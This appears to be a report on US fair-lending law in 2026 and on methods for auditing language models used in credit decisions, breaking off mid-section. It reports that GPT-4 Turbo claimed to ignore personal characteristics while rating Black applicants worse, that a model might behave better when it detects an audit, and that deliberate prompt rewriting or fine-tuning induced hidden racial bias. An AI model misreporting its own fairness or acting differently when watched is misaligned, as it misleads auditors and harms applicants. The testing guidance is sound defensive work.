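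Neither side can expect a court to defer to the version of the regulation it prefers, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects the question to reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

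### Two lawsuits against the rule

The advocacy groups National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy filed the first suit in the federal court in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026) identifies their co-plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, as fair-lending compliance companies, so the rule could reduce demand for what they sell. National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) names the CFPB and its acting director, Russell Vought, as defendants.

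The plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts ECOA and exceeds the agency's powers. According to NCLC, they also challenge how the CFPB made the rule, citing a 32-day comment period that included a holiday, thin responses to comments, an inadequate cost-benefit analysis and the lack of a small-business review panel. They add that Vought had no authority to act as director. A court could overturn the rule on procedural grounds alone, without settling whether ECOA covers discriminatory effects.

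Consumer Finance Monitor notes that the plaintiffs never asked for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on schedule. Both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027 under Judge Beryl Howell's timetable, so a decision before then is very unlikely.

The second suit, *National Urban League v. CFPB*, was filed in the federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). The other plaintiff is the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The plaintiffs, represented by the Legal Defense Fund and NCLC, challenge all three parts of the rule. With two suits filed, two courts could reach different answers. Creditors are subject to the revised regulation until one of them sets the rule aside.

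### Home loans and state law

Federal law still allows disparate-impact claims over home loans. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers these claims, but it set limits. A plaintiff must identify a policy that causes a statistical gap, not just show that the gap exists, and a defendant may keep a policy that serves a valid interest. For a lender using a language model, the policy might be the decision to use the model, the prompt or the choice of documents the model reads. Plaintiffs will probably have to say which of these produced the gap.

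HUD has its own regulation on discriminatory effects. When HUD (2023) reinstated the 2013 version, it noted that every federal appeals court to address the question before 2013 had accepted liability for such effects. HUD proposed repealing the regulation in January 2026, and the proposal was still pending when NCLC wrote in the middle of the year. Repeal would remove HUD's detailed rules on burdens of proof, but it would not change the Supreme Court's reading of the act, and borrowers could still sue.

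States add their own laws. New Jersey's rule, adopted in December 2025, expressly applies disparate impact to lending as well as to housing and employment, according to LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The 2024 proposal for that rule, as JD Supra describes it, covered any policy that "actually or predictably results in a disproportionately negative effect" on a protected class, including policies that an organisation had approved or announced but not yet put into practice. Under that wording, a lender could face a claim over a model it had approved but not yet used on applicants.

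The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down the New Jersey rule. It argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). LexBlog also lists Massachusetts, California, New York and Illinois as states where officials may act against practices with discriminatory effects. According to NCLC, New York's financial regulator has written to remind lenders of this. Maryland added a ban on discriminatory effects to its fair-housing law in May 2026. Colorado has a separate law on automated decisions.

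| Loan | Is a disparate-impact claim available in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Mortgage, home-equity or home-improvement loan, any state | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act |
| Card, car or personal loan in New Jersey | Yes, under the state rule, unless the bankers' suit succeeds |
| The same in California, Illinois, Massachusetts or New York | Probably, though the state laws differ |
| The same in a state without such a law | Only if a court rejects the CFPB's reading of ECOA |

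In July 2025 Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. Her office alleged that Earnest had failed to test its underwriting models for disparate impact. One model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which the office said penalised Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest also had a rule that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. The settlement required Earnest to test its models and set up a system for governing them.

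The Earnest case involved statistical models rather than language models, and it settled without a court ruling on the allegations. But a language model given a student's application would normally receive the name of the college too, and might have learned associations with it from its training text. Earnest's lawyers could identify the disputed variable, which may be harder to do with a language model.

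### Is correcting for impact itself discrimination?

The bankers' complaint about New Jersey rests on an objection the CFPB also makes. A lender that fears disparate-impact claims has to examine its results by race. If it then changes a policy because of what it finds, the argument goes, it has made a decision because of race, which is disparate treatment. In support, the agency cites *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected race-conscious university admissions, and Justice Antonin Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

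*Ricci* supports the objection only in part. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Court held that the city had discriminated against the successful candidates, since it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact suit. But the majority also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Scalia expressed broader doubts about disparate impact in a concurrence that no other justice joined.

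Commenters who opposed the CFPB's rule replied that the Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact under several statutes and that the Harvard case wasn't about disparate impact. They added that lending to one applicant, unlike admitting one to a university, doesn't have to mean rejecting another, and that the agency had given no example of a creditor using protected characteristics to avoid liability. The Constitution's equal-protection guarantee restrains governments, not private lenders, so a borrower who felt wronged by a private lender's correction would normally have to sue under a statute such as ECOA or the Fair Housing Act.

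The objection is strongest when the lender treats applicants differently by group. Telling the model to be lenient with immigrants, or setting a lower pass mark for them, would be disparate treatment even if the lender only wanted to close a gap. The objection is weakest when the lender only measures its results. Choosing a less discriminatory alternative falls between the two. If the lender in the example removes the letter from the prompt because it doesn't predict repayment, that reason applies equally to every applicant. The lender's position is much weaker if removing the letter makes the model noticeably less accurate and the sole purpose is to raise one group's approvals, particularly given the word "advantaging" in the new commentary. By analogy with *Ricci*, comparing candidate models before launch is safer than revising decisions made by a model already in use, but *Ricci* was an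 employment case and courts haven't yet settled this for credit models.

### Testing for treatment only, or for both

A lender that tests only for disparate treatment follows the current federal reading of ECOA and avoids creating a record of group disparities that a plaintiff might later obtain. It also saves money. The CFPB expects savings on statistical testing, documenting business needs and evaluating alternatives, though it had no data to estimate them.

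Part of that legal risk depends on how the lender tests. ECOA bars agencies and applicants from using a lender's self-test in discrimination cases only if the test creates information that the loan files don't already contain and the lender corrects any likely violation it finds. Sending invented applications through a language model would probably qualify, but a statistical analysis of the lender's real decisions, the usual way to look for disparate impact, would not.

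Limitation periods are a reason to test for both. Applicants generally have five years to sue under ECOA and two under the Fair Housing Act. Someone refused credit in December 2026 could therefore bring an ECOA claim until December 2031, and by then the courts may have rejected the rule or a new administration may have replaced it. Refusals before 21 July 2026 happened while the effects test was still in the regulation, and some can be challenged until mid-2031.

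ECOA reduces this risk for newer decisions because it protects creditors who follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later invalidates that rule. A lender that follows the revised regulation now can probably rely on this defence against an ECOA claim, but it would not help against a claim under the Fair Housing Act or state law.

Lenders that use language models have another reason to compare results by group, and it has little to do with litigation. The Leadership Conference's *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), published by a coalition of civil-rights groups, argues that laws against intentional discrimination can't deal with AI systems, because most developers don't design them to discriminate. The CFPB answers that disparate-treatment law still covers proxies and pretexts, and that disparate-impact liability could burden developers and impede models that widen access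 to credit. Even on the CFPB's view, a lender has to find a proxy before it can decide what to do about it. A lender can't look for proxies in a language model by reading a list of inputs, so comparing results by group may be the only practical way to notice that writing style is affecting the ratings.

Lenders also face some uncertainty in gathering the data for that comparison. Regulation B generally bars them from asking about race outside home lending, so they often estimate it from names and addresses. Commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep doing so. The CFPB didn't prohibit the practice, but it declined to give that confirmation, explaining that the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over the other laws involved.

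Testing for both disparate treatment and disparate impact is the only choice that matches the law for home loans, and for any loan in a state that recognises disparate impact. A lender that makes no home loans and operates only in states that don't recognise disparate impact can defensibly test for disparate treatment alone, provided it accepts that it may miss proxies for protected characteristics. A national lender that uses one model everywhere would have to ensure the model meets New Jersey's standard or run a separate process for New Jersey applicants.

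## Testing a language model for lending discrimination

Neither reading the prompt nor asking the model will show a lender whether its language model discriminates. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate in evaluating loan applications. It replied that it relied on objective criteria and ignored personal characteristics. In their experiment, the same model recommended approval for fewer Black applicants than white applicants with otherwise identical files.

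The lender has to run application files through the model and compare the results. A paired test changes one detail of a file, such as the applicant's name, and checks whether the answer changes, which mainly detects disparate treatment. An outcome test compares approval rates for real applicants from different groups and can reveal disparate impact. If the rates differ, the lender has to work out what in the files causes the gap and whether another set-up would work as well with a smaller one.

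### Measuring the model's own randomness

Before changing anything in an applicant's file, the lender should run the same file through the model several times, using the same prompt, model version and settings as for real applicants. Otherwise it may mistake random variation in the model's output for bias.

Setting the temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks its words) to zero reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) used language models to choose remedies for consumers' complaints about financial firms. When GPT-4o-mini, running at temperature zero, decided identical complaints again later, it chose the same remedy 97.2% of the time.

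### Running a paired test

Economists have long tested employers by sending them CVs that differ only in the name, and the same method works on a model.

1. Choose the files. Altered copies of real past applications are better than invented ones, and most should be near the cut-off, because a model that approves nearly everyone will pass any paired test.
2. Choose the signal of group, which can be a stated race, a name or a dialect, and make two versions of each file that differ in nothing else. Use many names for each group, since people can associate a single name with an age or a social class as well as a race.
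3. Run the two versions in separate sessions, so that the model never sees both.
4. Run a placebo test with two names from the same group. If these produce as many changes as names from different groups, the model is reacting to names in general.
5. Change a fact that should matter, such as a missed payment, to confirm that the model responds to it.
6. Count the pairs in which the two versions got different answers, and note which group each one favoured.

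Suppose a lender runs 1,000 pairs and gets these results.

| | Approved as group B | Refused as group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved as group A** | 640 | 48 |
| **Refused as group A** | 22 | 290 |

The model approved 688 files as group A and 662 as group B, a gap of 2.6 percentage points. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 70 pairs in which the two decisions differed. The model approved 48 of these only as group A and 22 only as group B. If the group had no effect, the lender would expect about 35 of each. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum, (48 − 22)² / 70, or about 9.7. Chance alone would produce a value at least that large about once in 500 tests, so it is unlikely to explain the gap. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1.0 to 4.2 points.

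Now suppose the model had given different answers to identical files in 60 of 1,000 repeats. Randomness could then account for most of the 70 disagreements, but it wouldn't explain why 26 more of them favoured group A than group B, because random changes are as likely to help one group as the other. The lender would have two problems: a small bias against group B, and answers on borderline applicants that depend partly on chance.

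A test with too few pairs can miss a real difference. With 100 pairs and the same underlying rates, the lender would expect about five disagreements one way and two the other. That gives a statistic of 1.3, below the usual threshold of 3.84, and the lender might wrongly conclude that the model was fair. It would be better to decide in advance how large a gap is tolerable and then check whether the whole confidence interval falls below it. Testing ten names on each of 100 files doesn't produce 1,000 independent pairs, so the analysis has to group results by file. A lender that tests ten signals on five prompts should expect two or three "significant" results by chance alone.

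When a model recommends an interest rate or a risk score instead of a yes or no, the lender needs both the average difference and the share of pairs that differ at all, because differences in opposite directions cancel out in an average. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) measured both, using mortgage prompts that stated a race.

If a model only writes credit memos, the lender can instead list the facts in each file that help or hurt the applicant and count how many of each appear in the memo under each name. An underwriter who can't see the names could also make a decision from each memo, which would show whether the differences in wording affect the decision.

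### What experiments on lending decisions have found

Bowen and colleagues released their mortgage audit in May 2024 and revised it in August 2025. They took 1,000 real applications from the data US mortgage lenders reported for 2022 and made six versions of each by pairing a race label, Black or white, with a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

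Labelling an applicant Black lowered the approval rate by 8.5 percentage points and raised the recommended interest rate by 0.35 points. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points had a similar effect on approvals, though the equivalent is about 52 points in the paper's introduction. The gaps were larger for weaker applicants. At a credit score of 654, a Black applicant was 13.3 points less likely to be approved, and the recommended rate was 0.47 points higher. On the average loan of $334,000, the higher rate would add about $35,700 in interest over 30 years.

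No lender should put an applicant's race in an underwriting prompt, so Bowen and colleagues repeated the experiment without stating race. One version used names that people tend to perceive as Black or white, and another used cities with larger or smaller Black populations. Both versions produced gaps in the recommendations. The researchers found similar patterns in eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Hispanic and older applicants also got worse recommendations, but there was no strong evidence of a difference between Asian and white applicants or between men and women. Bowen and colleagues don't expect lenders to use an off-the-shelf model for underwriting.

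A lender should test a model for bias against men as well as women, because ECOA protects both. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), from the US think tank Manhattan Institute, describes an experiment in which models chose between a man and a woman for promotions, university places and loans, then chose again with the genders swapped. Most models chose women slightly more often. Removing the gender field reduced the difference but didn't eliminate it, probably because the first names still revealed gender.

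Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England but wrote in a personal capacity, tested Google's Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications, using 15 typically Black names and 15 typically white ones (*Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, 2026). The model approved both groups at the same rate and with the same confidence, and the core findings held for a Llama 3.1 model and a Qwen2.5 model. The earlier audit, which found a gap, used different models and files, so the two results don't contradict each other.

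All these models are old by December 2026. The tested version of GPT-4 Turbo dates from January 2024, and Gemma 3, the newest of Tripathy and Buckmann's three models, dates from March 2025. Priest's November 2026 paper used GPT-5-mini, which came out in August 2025. Newer models may well behave differently, but Bowen and colleagues found gaps across several generations of models and concluded that better models aren't necessarily fairer. A lender can copy these test designs, but it can't assume that its own model has an 8.5-point gap or no gap.

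### When a model passes

Tripathy and Buckmann then looked inside the models that had passed. A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns the text into a long list of numbers. They compared these numbers for each pair of applications. The average difference between Black and white names started at zero and grew through nearly all of Gemma 3's 48 layers, even though it had no effect on the decisions.

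They then added this difference to the numbers in a middle layer, a technique called steering, and reversed nearly all the decisions. Steering worked much better in one direction than the other, and the direction that worked better in Gemma 3 was the opposite of the one in Qwen2.5. They concluded that the models had learned to suppress the information about race without losing it, and that testing outputs is therefore not enough.

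A lender could fairly discount the steering result and consider only its model's outputs, since no applicant can steer the model. But the researchers also introduced bias in two more ordinary ways. They had another language model repeatedly rewrite the prompt, and it found wordings that produced significant bias against Black names without explicitly requesting it. They also produced consistent bias by fine-tuning (further training) fewer than 6,000 of the model's parameters. Both were deliberate attacks, but lenders also rewrite prompts and fine-tune models for innocent reasons, and could bring out the same bias by accident. A pass therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested, and the lender should repeat the test whenever either changes.

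Testing a model's internals is harder for lenders than testing its answers because it requires the model's weights, which suppliers of closed models don't give their customers. Even with the weights, Tripathy and Buckmann couldn't trace the difference between names to specific features inside the model.

The model may also detect that it is being tested. A file that states the applicant's race, or a long run of near-identical applications with stereotyped names, looks like an academic audit, and models train on text that includes published audits. If a model is more careful when it detects an audit, it could pass the test and still discriminate against real applicants. No test can completely rule this out, but detection is less likely if the lender uses lightly altered real files in the normal format and leaves out any statement of race. The lender should also check whether its results for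 real applicants match the test results.

### Comparing approval rates

The **adverse impact ratio** is the approval rate for one group divided by the rate for the comparison group, normally the group with the highest rate. If a lender approves 54% of Black applicants and 72% of white applicants, the ratio is 54 / 72, or 0.75.

Analysts often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning. This four-fifths convention comes from guidelines on employee selection that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, the agencies would generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. ECOA, Regulation B and the Fair Housing Act don't contain the convention, so a ratio of 0.81 gives a lender no legal protection. Priest points out that even under the convention, smaller differences can count as adverse impact.

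The ratio also works badly when approval rates are high. If a lender approves 95% of white applicants and 85% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.89, which looks acceptable even though Black applicants are three times as likely to be refused (15% versus 5%).

Small samples cause the opposite problem. With 50 applicants in each group, approvals of 27 and 36 give the same ratio of 0.75, but a difference that large could plausibly be due to chance. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation if the approval rates were the same with 500 applicants in each group. The lender should always report a significance test or a confidence interval with the ratio.

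Part of any gap in refusal rates may reflect differences in credit risk. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024), which used mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019, found that controlling for applicants' characteristics cut the raw gaps by roughly half. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found that risk factors in its data explained all but one or two percentage points of the gap, and its analysis suggests that factors missing from the data explain at least part of the rest.

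A ratio of 0.75 is therefore a reason to investigate, and the next step is to compare applicants with similar credit scores, debts and incomes. If the language model also rates each applicant's "stability", and that rating is biased, controlling for it will hide the gap. The lender should control only for facts that the model had no part in producing.

A second measure, "equality of opportunity", covers only applicants who would repay. A model satisfies it by approving the same share of these applicants from each group. A model that approves 90% of the men who would repay but only 80% of the women fails, whatever its overall approval rates. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) used this measure alongside overall approval rates to compare how models treated men and women. Equality of opportunity comes closer to what most people mean by fair lending, but it is harder to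 measure because a lender rarely finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Estimating race

To calculate any of these figures, the lender needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. Mortgage lenders collect this information for federal reporting, but other lenders usually have to estimate race.

The usual method for estimating an applicant's race, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname and adjusts it for where the applicant lives. Suppose 60% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is (0.6 × 3) / (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1), or about 82%. The analyst can then include the applicant in both groups, with a weight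 of 0.82 in the Black group and 0.18 in the white group.

Estimating race from surname and address works reasonably well for testing a model that picks up race only from names and addresses, but less well for one that reads letters. Two people with the same surname on the same street get the same estimate, even if one is Black and the other is white. If the model marks down the Black applicant because of how the letter is written, the method spreads the penalty across both groups and understates the gap. A lender that uses free text should therefore be somewhat wary of a small estimated gap. Paired tests avoid this problem because the lender decides which group each test application signals.

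### Looking for proxies in free text

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* lists ZIP codes, surnames and language preference as possible proxies. All three can appear anywhere in a loan file, along with many details that nobody would think to list.

In November 2026 Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned that rent and employment records used in underwriting can serve as proxies for protected characteristics, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A rent record can reveal an applicant's neighbourhood, and a job history may include a church school or a gap for maternity leave. Lenders often see these records as helpful to applicants with thin credit histories. Both may also help predict repayment, so deleting them could make decisions worse and hurt those applicants.

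The lender can search for proxies in three steps. The first is to train a simple statistical model to guess each applicant's group from the text alone. If it does no better than chance, the text probably contains little that the language model could use as a proxy. If it does well, the words it relies on most are the first possible proxies to check.

A clue in the text does no harm if it doesn't affect the language model's ratings, so the second step is to remove or reword the suspect passages and run the files again. If the ratings change and the gap between groups narrows, the model was probably using the clue or something close to it.

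Finally, the lender should check whether the clue helps predict repayment after accounting for income, debts and credit history. For the personal lender whose model marks down people who learned English late in life, writing style does not help predict repayment, so the lender can hide it from the model without making the predictions worse.

Writing style needs a separate test, because a model's output may be unaffected by people's names but still vary with how they write. Priest cites earlier research in which language models gave harsher judgments of speakers of African American English, a prejudice that didn't appear when the prompt mentioned race explicitly. To test for this, the tester rewrites the same letter in several styles without changing the facts.

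Priest did this with complaints from the CFPB's public database. Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, meant to suggest writers who differed in age, education, social class and location. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, a model that gives probabilities for each option instead of writing text, then chose among no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. Writers who seemed older, college-educated or better-off got slightly more generous remedies. In the main test on 1,000 new complaints, no gap in how often people got money exceeded half a percentage point.

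Individual results varied much more. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. For GPT-5-mini, 22.9% of complaints got money when written in some styles but not in others. Most of this variation had little to do with the type of writer. All three systems would easily pass a four-fifths test, even though a complainant's wording could decide whether they got paid.

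The education and class gaps in GPT-4o-mini's decisions were linked mainly to vocabulary, grammar and politeness, and much less to the content of the complaint. The model was also poor at identifying the intended writers. It labelled 96% of the texts as written by young people and 92% as written by college graduates, but its decisions still varied with style. A lender therefore can't clear a model of discrimination by showing that it guesses applicants' backgrounds badly.

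These experiments involved complaints, so gaps in lending might be larger or smaller. Education and social class aren't prohibited bases under ECOA, though they often overlap with race and national origin. The 36 styles also didn't include English as a second language. The personal lender would have to write its own versions and should have someone check them, because rewriting can change the facts. When two other models compared a sample of Priest's rewrites with the originals, one flagged a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of them and the other in 11.7%. Removing the flagged versions made little difference to the results.

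### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A less discriminatory alternative is another model or policy that serves the lender's purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups. With a scorecard, analysts look for one by adding and removing variables. With a language model, they can try more kinds of changes, most of which take little effort.

One possible change is to the wording of the prompt. Bowen and colleagues ran every application again with the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. The gap in approvals disappeared, and the gap in interest rates fell from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. They don't claim that the sentence would work everywhere, and their prompts stated the applicant's race, which made it obvious what the model should ignore. The sentence may work less well against bias triggered by a writing style that the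 model doesn't associate with any group. Legally, this is one of the safer changes because every applicant's file gets the same instruction.

The format of the loan data can also affect a model's predictions. Azime and colleagues gave ten open models the same loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States in several layouts, including a list of fields, a string of short statements such as "age is 32, sex is female", and an ordinary sentence about a 32-year-old woman applying for a loan. The short statements and the ordinary sentences tended to give more accurate predictions, but they also widened the gaps between men and women. A developer who chooses a layout for convenience might not realise that it affects fairness.

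Adding examples of past applications to the prompt improved accuracy by 4.9% to 59.6%, but its effect on fairness varied by country. If the examples show a lender's past decisions, the model may also copy any bias in them. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024), on mortgage underwriting models, separates gaps caused by biased decisions in the training data from gaps caused by real differences in applicants' finances. Better examples might fix the first kind but won't fix the second, which may call for policies outside the lender's control.

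The models Azime and colleagues tested, which date from 2024 or earlier, also performed poorly overall. Given the plain list of fields and no examples, none predicted loan outcomes as well as a simple logistic regression, the kind of statistical model behind many scorecards. With other layouts, only a few results were better than the regression's, and only modestly. Newer language models may do better, but a lender that compares language models only with one another could miss the best alternative, which may be an ordinary scorecard.

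For free text, the lender can have a model **rewrite every letter in one plain style** before the rating. In Priest's experiment, this cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its class gap by 87%, while leaving the model about as sensitive to the facts. But it reversed two of Jev's gaps, so that younger and less educated writers did slightly better. It also didn't make individual decisions more stable. A lender that tries this has to test it on its own model.

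Using another model or a different cut-off can also change the gap. The lender can compare all these options by running each on past loans and recording the approval rates and the share of approved borrowers who defaulted. The table shows invented results for the personal lender.

| Set-up | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Adverse impact ratio | Defaults among approved borrowers |
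|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, full file | 72% | 54% | 0.75 | 3.0% |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 72% | 56% | 0.78 | 3.0% |
| Letter removed | 71% | 58% | 0.82 | 3.0% |
| Different model | 70% | 60% | 0.86 | 3.6% |
| Lower pass mark | 80% | 67% | 0.84 | 3.9% |

The default rates are less certain than they look, because the lender only knows whether the people it lent to repaid. If the lender has tried dozens of set-ups, the best result is partly luck, so it should test that set-up again on files it didn't use in the search.

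Removing the letter is the easy choice because it narrows the gap without adding defaults, and the lender already has a neutral reason for doing it. The different model narrows the gap further, but it would mean about 60 more defaults on 10,000 loans. Whether it still serves the lender's purpose "about as well" depends on how much those defaults cost, and no US rule sets a figure. The lower pass mark raises approvals for both groups, so the lender can expect some extra defaults, though the interest on the additional loans might cover them. Before deciding on either, the lender could try removing the letter from the different model's files too, since the table only shows the effect of one change at a time.

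## Writing adverse-action notices that state the real reasons

A language model can draft an adverse-action notice in seconds, but its false reasons read as smoothly as its true ones, so the lender needs a way to check them. The lender can calculate how much each factor counted if a conventional scoring model made the decision, but if the language model made it, the lender has only the model's explanation and what can be learned by testing the model.

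### What the notice must contain

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives the lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses an incomplete application or takes adverse action on an existing account, the 30 days run from that action. A written notice must name the lender, the action taken and the federal agency that oversees the lender's compliance, and include a standard paragraph about ECOA. It must also contain either the specific reasons or an explanation of how to get them.

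A lender that leaves the reasons out of the notice must supply them within 30 days if the applicant asks within 60 days of the notice, so it may have to explain a refusal three months later. By then the supplier may have updated or retired the language model, so it is safer to work out and store the reasons on the day of the decision.

Lighter rules apply to some lenders and borrowers. A business with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous calendar year can give the whole notice orally.

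The notice must give specific reasons, including the principal ones. Under Regulation B, the common explanations that an applicant didn't meet the lender's internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score are not sufficient. By the same logic, "our AI system rated your application as high risk" would not be enough.

The CFPB's commentary doesn't set a number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough. If a scoring system made the decision, the reasons must "relate only to those factors actually scored", and the lender must include every principal reason. For example, if a principal reason was the age of her car, the lender has to disclose "age of automobile", even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

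The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons from a scorecard. The lender can name the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for applicants who barely passed, or below the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results. A language model that reads a file and returns a rating doesn't score each factor separately, so the lender can't make either comparison.

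Many lenders start from the sample forms in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. The best-known form has a checklist of 23 reasons, from "bankruptcy" to "length of employment", plus a space for others. Proper use of the form satisfies the duty to state reasons, but ticking the closest reason isn't proper use. A lender that considers only references from banks, for example, must write "insufficient bank references", not the broader "insufficient credit references". A language model that has seen thousands of such notices in training will tend to use the stock phrases instead of the specific reason.

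### The separate notice about credit reports

A refusal based even partly on a consumer report also requires an FCRA notice under the statute *Requirements on users of consumer reports* (govinfo). According to the Federal Reserve, a lender that used a credit score must disclose the score, the range of possible scores and the key factors that lowered the score. The lender can list up to four factors, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries.

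The sample forms also include the reporting agency's name and contact details and a statement that the agency played no part in the decision. The applicant has 60 days to ask for a free copy of the report. If the lender used information from an outside source that isn't a reporting agency, she can ask in writing what kind of information it was. That would probably include anything an agent found by looking up her employer on the web.

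The key factors behind a credit score can differ from the lender's reasons for refusing credit. An applicant might have a mediocre score because her credit history is short, while the lender refused her because her debts were too high for her income. The notice then needs both explanations. Under the commentary, a lender doesn't satisfy ECOA by listing the score's key factors or by saying that it obtained and used a credit report. If late payments in the report led to the refusal, the notice must give late payments as the reason. A language model given both the score factors and the reasons for refusal could easily merge them, so the lender should fill in the two parts of the notice separately.

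### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars, which were statements of policy for the agencies that enforce consumer law. One of them, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), concluded that a lender can't use an algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB noted that methods for explaining a model's output after the fact only approximate the model. It expected lenders to validate these methods, but warned that this may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret.

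The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) covered the sample forms. If a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender treats profession as a guide to income. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably also be too vague, and the lender would need to give details such as the type of shop or goods.

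The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the agency withdrew 67 documents. NCLC (2025) points out that the CFPB objected to guidance in general and criticised none of the individual interpretations. The agency also said it didn't intend to prioritise enforcement against firms that depart from the withdrawn documents. Private plaintiffs can still use the circulars' reasoning, but courts will give it weight only to the extent that they find it persuasive. The circulars never bound lenders, and most of their content rests on law that is still in force.

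| Point in the circulars | Basis now |
|---|---|
| Complex models get no exemption from giving reasons | ECOA and section 1002.9, which contain no such exemption |
| The closest reason on a checklist isn't enough | Appendix C |
| The lender must disclose a factor even if it seems irrelevant | The commentary, for scoring systems |
| The lender must validate after-the-fact explanations | No direct equivalent; an inference from the rule that reasons be accurate |
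| "Insufficient projected income" doesn't cover profession | No direct equivalent; an inference from the bank-references example |
| "Purchasing history" is too vague | No direct equivalent; an inference from the word "specific" |

According to the text of ECOA on govinfo, a statement of reasons meets the statute's requirements "only if it contains the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". The CFPB's 2026 rule, which removed the effects test from Regulation B, did not change the notice requirements.

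### When a conventional model makes the decision

Lenders can limit a language model to writing up a decision that another model has made. The scoring model predicts the risk of default, a separate calculation divides that risk among the factors to produce an attribution, and the language model puts the attribution into sentences.

Suppose a lender refuses applicants whose predicted risk of default is above 10%, and an applicant for a personal loan has a predicted risk of 19%. The lender compares her with a reference applicant who only just qualifies, at 8%, and has to explain the difference of 11 percentage points. All the numbers are invented.

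| Factor | Applicant | Reference | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent credit inquiries | 5 | 1 | +4 points |
| Card balances as a share of limits | 92% | 45% | +3 points |
| Length of credit history | 14 months | 6 years | +3 points |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 38% | 33% | +2 points |
| Time in current job | 4 years | 3 years | −1 point |

These contributions are **Shapley values**, which come from a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. The calculation starts with the reference applicant and switches her factors one at a time to the real applicant's values, recording how much the risk changes at each step. It repeats this for every possible order and averages each factor's changes. In this model, switching the inquiries always adds 4 points. High balances and a short history add 6 points together but nothing on their own. Whichever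 of the two is switched second gets all 6 points, and each is second in half of the orders, so each averages 3.

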